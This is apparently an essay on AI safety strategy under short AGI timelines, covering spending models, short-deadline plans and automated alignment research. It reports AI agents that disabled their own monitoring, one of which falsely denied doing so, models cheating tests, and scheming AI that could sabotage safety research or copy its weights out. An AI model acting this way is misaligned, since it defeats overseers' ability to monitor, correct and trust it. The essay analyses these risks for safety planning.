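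The advice to work on short timelines also assumes that one can be useful quickly. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes newcomers who become convinced that time is short and drop everything for research that might help soon, even though many lack the experience to contribute much by then. The post recommends that they estimate how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042 and compare what they could achieve in each case. A newcomer who could do almost nothing by 2027 has little leverage if AGI arrives then, however neglected the problem is. This difficulty is growing for everyone. METR's assessment of Anthropic made AGI in 2027 look more likely, but people now have about thirteen months until the end of that year to prepare, down from almost two years when Taylor and MacAskill published their note in January 2026.

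Taylor and MacAskill advise funders who want to prevent takeover to concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, since new organisations take time to build and new researchers take time to train. A later date would let funders expand their giving gradually. A slower takeoff might also give them a long period in which they could pay for AI researchers that were about as capable as people and under reliable control. Once funders found an AI system that did a job well, they could run as many copies as their budget allowed, without the delay of recruiting. This argument is convincing for very large sums, but a small donor who knows of an understaffed team that could hire next month is in much the same position as a direct worker.

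Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the long-run trajectory focus on long timelines, such as 2045, a later date than for any other group. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover in those timelines, and so to benefit from their work. This matters more when the chance of avoiding takeover on short timelines is low. A person who thinks that chance is 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2045 should count the same improvement as worth five times more in 2045. For a person who puts the chance at 70% in 2027, the improvement can be worth at most about 1.4 times more in 2045 (1 / 0.7), even if humanity is then certain to avoid takeover. A modest loss of influence over AI projects by 2045 would cancel out that gain. For anyone fairly optimistic about avoiding takeover, the choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether later attempts to improve the future would achieve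 more than earlier ones, and Taylor and MacAskill say they are unsure whether they would.

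## When should money and labour be spent?

Funders and researchers who have chosen an arrival date to prepare for must still decide when to act. A funder can give away a million dollars this year, or invest it and give away more in 2032. A researcher can study today's AI models, or spend the next three years training other researchers. Nobody knows the deadline, which makes this harder than an ordinary planning problem, and money that a funder is still saving when transformative AI arrives may do no good at all. Theorists worked out most of the principles between 2014 and 2022, when forecasters expected transformative AI much later than they do now. Their reasoning favours building up people and money while the deadline is far away, and working directly on the problem once the deadline is near.

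### Which work gains from waiting

Toby Ord described the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). One reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, which Ord compared to nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later find that another risk mattered more, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same decade of work would probably do more good later, when people know more.

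Ord also gave four reasons to start some kinds of work early. *Course setting* means working out whether a movement is heading in the right direction, and a correction is worth more the sooner it comes. *Self-improvement* covers education, better organisation and political influence. These last, so getting them early leaves more years to use them. *Growth* means using labour now to get more later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, but warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. *Serial depth* is a reason to start early on work with many stages, because each stage must be finished before the next begins.

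He concluded that people should build general-purpose resources first and leave most research on specific risks until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction had ten times as much. He allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk was real or to win academic credibility, but valued it mainly for the growth and direction it would bring.

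Those figures assumed that roughly human-level AI was about 25 to 35 years away. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for it was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. Both of his multipliers shrink as that date gets closer. For someone preparing for arrival in 2027, nearsightedness matters little, and a recruit who needs three years of training will be too late. The principles that favoured movement building in 2014 therefore support direct work for anyone who expects AI next year.

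### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Ord's argument treats the deadline as roughly known. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, considered what changes when the deadline is very uncertain. He turned the argument based on neglectedness into a calculation.

He compared "soon", meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with "later", meaning in the 50 years after that. Since nobody knew how hard AI safety was, even to the nearest factor of ten, he assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work, so that each doubling helps equally. One extra unit of work is then worth 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. The value of a little extra work on the soon problem (*S*), compared with the later one (*L*), is

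*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

where *p* is the chance of facing each problem and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of chances, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the soon problem was therefore worth about three times as much, even though his colleagues thought that AI was much more likely to come later.

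This version assumes that work done today attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that all work on a problem grows exponentially from what people have already done. Raising the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher for ever, and with logarithmic returns that is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. All that matters is how likely each problem is and how much past work, *h*, there is to build on:

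*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*)/*h*(*S*)

The median estimate for the ratio of past work was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. In this version, work on the later problem is therefore about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value, with a weak case for more work on early arrival. But the estimates varied widely. Those for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using a different colleague's numbers could reverse the answer.

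His "soon" period ends in 2035, so today it covers the 2027 and 2035 scenarios. If the two periods were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, the ratios would rise to 15 and 3, and both versions would favour the "soon" problem. But the amount of past work has changed. In an essay for Forethought, Ord worries that people working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it. If the two periods are equally likely, the growth version favours the later problem once people have done more work on early arrival than on late arrival.

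### How fast a funder should spend

A funder can save a dollar and earn interest on it, but an hour that a researcher doesn't use this year is lost unless it goes into training, recruiting or earning. The question of when to spend therefore matters more for money than for labour. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a model to answer it.

In the model, a single funder divides money each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Both research and influence have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research (2^0.3 = 1.23), so it is better to spread spending over many years than to concentrate it in a few. Knowledge loses about 3% of its relevance a year, and influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete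 for it. Savings grow by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%.

Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness. The funder wants to maximise

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AGI arrives at time *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and *d* is a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Each dollar saved earns interest but has almost no effect if AGI arrives before the funder spends it. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the best decisions over time, and solved the resulting equations numerically. This method does not always find the best schedule.

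The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures for the hard cases elsewhere in their text, but every rate is well above what funders were then spending, which they estimate at no more than 3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms if the problem was of medium difficulty and the median was 2030, by 15% if the median was 2040, and by under 2% if the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

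The sooner AGI arrives, the higher the best spending rate, however difficult the problem is. How difficulty affects that rate depends on when AGI arrives. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, early spending falls on the flat bottom of the S-curve, so a funder does better to save until they have enough money to reach the steep part, but if AGI is close, they have no time to save.

Some other results surprised Cook and Corlouer. A "fire alarm", a period of clear warning before AGI in which the funder can still spend some money, raised the best rate of spending even before the alarm. The best rate was also higher for research that depends on a long series of steps and for research that many people could do in parallel. A larger starting fortune raised the rate too, because the funder could move directly towards the steep part of the curve.

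*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also models a community that can either build up its skills, people and trust or use them up in a "crunch" of direct work. In the model, the community's effort peaks after the year in which AI is most likely to arrive. This makes some sense because most of the probability in a right-skewed forecast lies after the most likely year, and the community keeps growing in the meantime. But the plan would be disastrous if AI arrived in the most likely year. A reader of the forum copy found the late peak so counterintuitive that they thought it might count against the whole model.

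The model has about 40 inputs, which are now out of date, and Cook admitted spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in effective altruism, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within weeks of publication. In their equations, money grows smoothly from what is already there, so the model cannot represent such a collapse or the sudden arrival of new donors. They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out safety research the funder does not pay for. In November 2022 Cook allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs and found that the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year, though Cook ran few simulations. The finding that funders should spend faster when AI is closer is much more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

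*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong date. It compares a forecast with a median of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast, then switched to the earlier one and changed the spending plan to match, raised its chance of success by about 40%. Switching in the other direction raised it by about 20%. If safety was hard, however, the worst mistake was to be confident of early arrival and wrong, because the funder would have spent money that could have grown. Changes in confidence of less than ten percentage points made almost no difference, so a funder need not revise the budget after every new forecast.

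### The discount on slow projects

People choosing between projects can use a much simpler calculation. If a project is useless unless it pays off before transformative AI arrives, then

expected value = value if it pays off in time × chance that AI arrives later than that

Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have had with no deadline. He once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

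The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues leads to a very different discount. Their range for the chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 has a midpoint of 50%. Suppose someone uses that as the chance of transformative AI within a year, and assumes a 70% chance within three years and 80% within five. The table compares this with Ord's forecast. In Ord's column, the three-year and five-year figures come from his numbers, and the others are illustrative.

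| Project pays off in | Value kept, Ord's forecast | Value kept, median around the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 95% |
| 1 year | 97% | 50% |
| 3 years | 90% | 30% |
| 5 years | 80% | 20% |

Suppose an author could write either the book or a policy report that would take a year, and the book would do twice as much good as the report if both came out in time. On Ord's forecast, the book is worth 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 and the report 1 × 0.97 = 0.97, so the author should write the book. On the earlier forecast, the book is worth 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 and the report 1 × 0.50 = 0.5, so the author should write the report.

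The report may also come too late, so the book's disadvantage is smaller than the 20% figure suggests. To match the report, the book has to be 2.5 times as valuable on the earlier forecast (0.50 / 0.20), but only 1.2 times as valuable on Ord's. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time. A book three times as valuable as the report would be the better choice on both forecasts. But to match something the author could finish in three months, the book would have to be nearly five times as valuable on the earlier forecast.

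Neglectedness makes the test harder for slow projects. Suppose the report would do three times as much good if AI arrived within five years, because so few people are preparing for that. On Ord's forecast, the report is then worth 0.17 × 3 + 0.80 × 1 = 1.31, and the book has to be 1.6 times as valuable to match it. On the earlier forecast, the book has to be 5.5 times as valuable. Ord notes that neglectedness can matter more than the risk of finishing too late, and on his forecast it does in this example.

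The calculation undervalues slow projects in some ways. A half-finished research programme may be worth something, and a book on how to govern AI could still be useful after AI has started to transform the world. Lifland's group also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expects one should put more weight on later dates. Even forecasters who expect AI soon leave some chance that slow projects will finish in time. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, one of the three forecasters gave an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. That left a 20% chance of a longer wait, even for AI that could do little more than replace programmers. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier in response to METR's report.

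### Can work for a long wait be put off?

A common argument is that people should prepare for early AI arrival now and leave preparation for late arrival until later. If AI has not arrived by 2030, they can change their plans with years to spare. Someone who prepares for 2045 won't have time to change plans if AI arrives in 2027. Working on the early scenario first therefore keeps more options open, even for someone who thinks late arrival is more likely.

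This argument is a good one for work that people can do just as well later. For example, a study of how to monitor the AI systems of 2040 will be easier to write in 2038. As Forethought notes, work on the early arrival of advanced AI can also build a research community that later turns to other problems, so choosing it doesn't necessarily neglect the long run.

The argument fails for *serial work*, whose steps must follow one another. Suppose a programme needs eight years and AI arrives at the end of 2035. A team that starts now finishes in late 2034. A team that waits three years to see whether AI comes early finishes in late 2037, even if it hires twice as many people. Waiting also holds back growth. If a field can grow by 10% to 25% a year, starting three years late leaves it 25% to 49% smaller on any later date. The loss is smaller if growth would have levelled off before AI arrived,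 since the field then has time to catch up.

It is unclear how much work is serial. In 2014 Ord was less sure of this consideration than of any other, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, most of it can wait. Building institutions and training senior people seem to take much longer. Serial work meant for long timelines is therefore worth starting now if its steps would take most of the time available. Other work for long timelines is much less urgent.

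### Why money is hard to spend in a hurry

If timelines are short, money becomes available faster than the trained people and working organisations that could use it. The recent record of the largest AI safety funder shows how fast spending can rise and what limits it.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave shorter timelines as one reason for the increase. Another was that a wave of new donations might be coming, and organisations that grow now will be able to use that money well.

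A billion dollars is a quarter of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer took as the field's entire capital in 2022. The fortunes behind AI safety have grown a great deal since, so funders now spend less than 25% of their capital a year. Even so, the complaint that funders spend too slowly is much weaker than it was.

In May the shortage had seemed to be of people to approve grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, said that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million immediately. The reply was that some groups did not want to depend on one funder, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's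 standard, and others were waiting for someone to have time to assess them.

A recruitment post is likely to stress the shortage, but the reply is believable, and part of the problem turned out to be procedure. Coefficient Giving has since cut steps from its reviews, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is founding an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Smaller funders move quickly too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Manifund, a platform that can make grants within days.

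Approving grants faster does not increase the number of trained people, though. Coefficient Giving still says that its impact is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Grant money can also take years to be used. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years. If a three-year grant began in September 2026 and paid out evenly, more than half of it would be unspent at the end of 2027. Large grants made now are therefore partly a bet that the money will still be useful in 2028 and 2029, even if the funder is in a hurry.

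Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimated in September that the next wave of funding would be $40 billion a year and would depend on two stock-market listings. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicted that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Only part of this money will go to AI safety, but even a small part could far exceed what the field knows how to spend.

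This money is also likely to be most plentiful when it is hardest to use. Shares in AI companies will probably rise sharply if AI advances quickly, but funders will have little time to turn the gains into trained people. If progress stalls, they will have plenty of time, but the shares may crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several major safety funders are heavily exposed. A commenter on a draft suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be much less valuable after a crash. That may be true of emergency work, but a crash that delayed transformative AI until 2035 would create the kind of scenario Forethought advises funders to focus on. A funder who follows that advice has good reason to move some money out of AI shares before a crash.

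## What can be done if only a year or two remains?

If AI takes over its own research by the end of 2027, much of the new money for AI safety will arrive too late to train anyone. People who already have the skills will have to do the work, using techniques that exist or nearly do. Several researchers wrote plans for this case in 2024 and 2025, when the deadline was two or three years away. Since then, AI companies have made progress on outside scrutiny but have not shown that they can meet even the plans' minimum requirements. The plans also depend heavily on AI doing much of the safety research, but so far AI does this well only on problems where people can easily measure success.

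### Plans for a 2027 deadline

In *Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines* (December 2024), Nikola Jurkovic divided the coming years into the periods before and after AI automates research. Jurkovic also listed prerequisites that were still unmet and actions that would be robustly good. Jurkovic now works at METR and helped Kinniment and colleagues with their November 2026 measurements of AI's research abilities.

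The division matters because AI advances faster in the second period. Before automation, a company can spend six months improving its security and still be protecting much the same kind of model at the end. After automation, six months might bring several generations of AI, so anything that needs a long stretch of human attention has to be finished in the first period.

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research published a more detailed plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He imagined an AI company that was sure it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out any plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed AGI by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready for such a company. He thought his own suggestions were nowhere near sufficient, and published them mainly to prompt better ones.

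He expected that in 2027 an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company. This forecast has held up well, since Lifland and colleagues now predict something similar for the same year. On that schedule, nearly two thirds of the time he had to work with has passed.

Hobbhahn named two things that companies must achieve, at a minimum, to avoid a catastrophic default outcome. The first is to secure their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model. If someone stole the weights, or the AI copied itself out of the company's computers, nobody could ensure that the copy ran with safeguards. Hobbhahn asked for at least "SL4" on a five-level security scale, which roughly means being able to stop most attacks by the most capable national hacking agencies.

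The second is that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The company would use this AI to work out how to make the next one safe, so if it were scheming, it could sabotage that work and leave later AIs unsafe too.

This second requirement may already apply. Cotra roughly estimates that research labour at Anthropic has sped up about tenfold, so companies should not assume they have until late 2027 to find out whether their research models are trustworthy.

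### What fits into the time left

A year or two leaves no time for new institutions or long training, and it also weakens the case for basic research. Hobbhahn assumed there would be no breakthrough in *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model) or *scalable oversight* (supervising AI that is better at a task than its supervisors). He wanted work in both fields to continue, but thought it too risky to rely on solving their fundamental problems first.

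His highest priorities are therefore improved versions of existing tools. Companies should keep their models reasoning in text that people can read, even if this makes ordinary uses twice as expensive and high-stakes uses five times as expensive. Each company should have a full team dedicated to building and testing systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions. Companies should also limit what a model can do for as long as they cannot trust it. Researchers need to learn much more about when models scheme, for example by searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming. He compared these measures to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about airbags or seatbelts.

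Most of these jobs have to be done inside the companies. An outsider can invent a better way to monitor models, but only the company can use it on systems it has not released. The most useful technical work for outsiders is work that a company could adopt within weeks.

Security is an example of urgent work that needs an early start. Hobbhahn doubted that any company could meet every requirement of SL5, the highest security level, within two or three years. Some measures take years to develop and may not seem necessary until the company automates its research, so they will be ready only if someone starts them long before then. With about a year left, companies have to choose measures they can finish in time. One of his less demanding suggestions is to give security staff each new model about three months before its release, so they can use it to find and fix weaknesses.

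People may also do more good by preparing work for AI than by doing it themselves. Hobbhahn suggested that safety researchers might best spend the remaining time writing a hundred project proposals for automated researchers to carry out later. Choosing research questions would then matter more than the experiments people can still run. He had not thought this through, and researchers who stop doing experiments may get worse at judging which proposals are good.

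The plan assumes that governments will not act in time. A commenter on the post agreed that this was plausible, but sketched another plan in case they do. It would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and people chosen and trained to explain the risk to senior officials. It would also include detailed proposals for an international project or for checking that companies follow new rules, in case politicians suddenly wanted them. The commenter argued that the American government is hard to predict and has changed course quickly before, as when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

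If a government acts within a year, it will probably do so through its executive branch. A president or minister can use existing legal powers within days or weeks, whereas a new law usually takes many months and a new agency then has to recruit staff. Emergency plans are therefore worth writing now. They take little work, they need nobody's agreement until a crisis comes, and most would still be useful if AI arrived in 2032. One gap the commenter identified is what the other AI companies should do if a single company gains an insurmountable lead. They could merge with it and help with safety, or join in pressing the government to intervene. They will choose better if they have discussed the options beforehand.

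### How long a leading company can afford to stop

How much safety work a company can do at the critical moment depends on how far ahead it is and how much of that lead it will give up. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described four plans for dealing with misaligned AI, A to D, based on how much political will there is and therefore how much time a developer can spend on safety. Plan A assumes the most of both. Under Plan D, the leading company may keep training stronger models whatever its safety team thinks.

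Greenblatt uses "Plan A" for any plan that can count on a great deal of political will. The AI Futures Project has a separate scenario of the same name, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as a year-by-year account of the best path the group can imagine from now to 2040.

Plan C best fits a short deadline with a careful company in the lead. Greenblatt and a co-author set it out in a roadmap, which another writer condensed in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. They assume the leading company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and its leaders would accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Even so, they say a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". They also expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan recommends.

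The roadmap has four phases. In the first, the company prepares while its AI is too weak to be a major danger or to transform safety research. This phase ends when AI makes research labour about three times as fast. In the second, scheming becomes a serious worry and AI becomes very useful for safety work. In the third, the company stops making its AI more capable and spends most of its lead on safety. In the fourth, it hands management of AI development to the AI.

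Going by METR's figures, Anthropic has probably left the first phase. Under Cotra's method, METR's main estimate implies a labour speed-up well above three times. Even the lower estimate of 1.4, if AI caused all of it, implies a speed-up of about three times. The preparations that the roadmap assigns to the first phase should therefore be finished or nearly finished by now.

The argument for pausing late, when the AI is more dangerous, is that a month's pause achieves more if AI can do more of the safety work. A company that can pause for only a few months should therefore do so once its AI can automate both AI research and the accompanying safety work. Smarter AI than that would be harder to trust, and people would struggle to understand its research quickly enough to benefit.

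The argument changes if security is poor. If Chinese developers advance mainly by copying stolen American models and methods, they will slow down when the leading American company does, so that company would lose very little of its lead by stopping early. It would be in a much weaker position if its rivals made progress on their own.

Stopping at the right moment also requires the company to recognise it. METR's review of Anthropic's mid-July models suggests that even experts with access to internal data may disagree about whether a company has crossed an early-warning threshold. They may also disagree about a later threshold, when each week of argument uses up part of the lead. Greenblatt and his co-author expect companies to race past the important thresholds without choosing to. They expect AI to end up in charge because people can no longer follow what it is doing.

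The leader has other options, but they are harder. It could stop for good, let rivals overtake it, put everything into safety research and offer them the results. According to the roadmap, this is politically unlikely inside any company, and rivals might not use the research. Another idea is to emulate human brains on computers, so that people could think as fast as AI. One very uncertain guess is that this would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which makes it almost hopeless under Plan C.

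### Getting AI to do the safety research

Both Hobbhahn's plan and the Plan C roadmap rely on AI to do most of the safety research. The basic reason, given in Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up its own improvement while safety depends on a small number of slow human researchers. The remedy is to build an AI that is safe to use and at least as good at safety research as the top human experts. Many fast copies of it would then work out how to align a more capable successor.

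Joe Carlsmith also argues that aligning a human-level AI researcher first, then using its help to align a superintelligence, must be at least as feasible as aligning a superintelligence without help. People who could align a superintelligence on their own could certainly align a human-level researcher, so starting with the researcher doesn't rule out any option they had. Its help might also let people succeed where they would have failed alone.

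At some point, people would stop checking the work and defer to the AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that the first AI given this responsibility need not be perfect, because a good enough one would make its successors better aligned and wiser than itself, and they would do the same for theirs. The paper calls the range of starting points from which this works a "basin of good deference", and says it is unclear how easy the basin is to reach. It tentatively guesses that an AI that started out well would have more than a 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with about a month's lead, so the difficult part is reaching that starting point.

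The time for all this could be very short. Suppose a company is six months ahead, keeps one month in reserve for after the handover, and pauses for the other five. The table uses Cotra's formula for research progress to estimate roughly how many months of safety progress at the old pace would fit into those five months, if computing power for safety stayed the same.

| AI makes labour faster by | Labour and compute equally important | Labour more important (powers of 0.7 and 0.3) | Only labour matters |
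|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 16 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 30 times | 27 months | 54 months | 150 months |

Hobbhahn hoped that AI could fit a century of safety research into less than a year, which would require progress more than 100 times as fast. With the same compute, a 100-fold speedup would take 10,000 times the labour if labour and compute are equally important. The real figures are probably better than those in the first column, because Redwood Research expects safety research to depend more on thinking and less on computing power than capabilities research does. A company that has stopped training its next model can also give the spare computers to its safety researchers. With ten times the compute as well as ten times the labour, five months would be worth about four years in the first column. People have already worked on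 alignment for longer than that without solving it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested how much safety research AI can do. It gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23. After five more days, the copies of Claude scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

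Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. This was a weak test because the company tried only one idea at that scale. However, it also noted that AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

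In the second experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the results. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

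The agents also beat the best ideas from a group of 28 experienced safety researchers, after an average of about six hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the AI. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. More strikingly, an automated researcher used only about 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. This partly addresses the doubts raised by the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but only for faults that someone already knew how to measure.

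A scheming AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas, and a company in a hurry might not find out in time. Current models sometimes cheat without any sign of a long-term plan. One of Anthropic's agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete.

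Honest AI could still produce research that is wrong in ways nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Reducing a measured fault is a crisp task, but it is a fuzzy one to decide whether a good score means a much smarter AI will behave well in the real world. People may consistently misjudge such questions, and AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to catch.

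Combining the evidence is another fuzzy task. Suppose a company gives a new model five tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But suppose copies of the same AI designed all five tests, and there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all useless. The chance of missing the schemer is then about 5%, more than 150 times higher, even though the company sees the same five passes. Adding more tests designed by the same AI would hardly reduce this risk, because they would probably share the flaw.

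Other sciences usually recover from such errors when a later experiment exposes them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research cannot safely rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned AI.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He argues that companies also need to check AI's work in commercial research, so they have a commercial incentive to get better at it. AI could first do an enormous amount of crisp research, including research on how to detect scheming and evaluate arguments, and people could then use those methods to check the fuzzy work. This is the best available answer, and the 2026 experiments support its first step. But it is weaker on short timelines because the steps must happen in order. A company with a five-month pause would have to do the crisp research, use it to build better ways of checking, and then apply those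 to the hardest questions. Carlsmith worries that the improvements might come too late in an intelligence explosion.

### How ready the companies were in late 2026

Neither of Hobbhahn's minimum requirements looks assured. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. They also say companies are not on track to align such a system. These are outsiders' judgements, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But if they are right about the risk of theft, a leading company has less time to pause than its apparent lead suggests.

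OpenAI has provided more direct evidence about whether AI can be trusted to leave its own safeguards alone. In October it described two recent cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Two incidents do not show that the agents had a hidden goal, but they are serious for any short-timeline plan because the agents weakened the monitoring that is supposed to catch a scheming AI.

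OpenAI has shown that a bad test result can change its plans. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the tests had found more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Hobbhahn wanted company leaders to agree in advance on what evidence would make them stop, and this is a step in that direction. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that holds back a product can also still use the model for its own research, where most of the danger lies according to these plans. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks addresses that danger more directly, though the delay is well within the three months that Hobbhahn's imaginary company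 would accept.

The companies have made more progress on outside scrutiny. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

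These arrangements suit a short deadline because they use existing organisations and need no new law. But they are voluntary, and heavy redactions, like Anthropic's to METR's assessment, may leave governments and rival companies aware of a problem but unable to judge how serious it is.

Assessors also depend on what employees tell them, which was at issue when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the company's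 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

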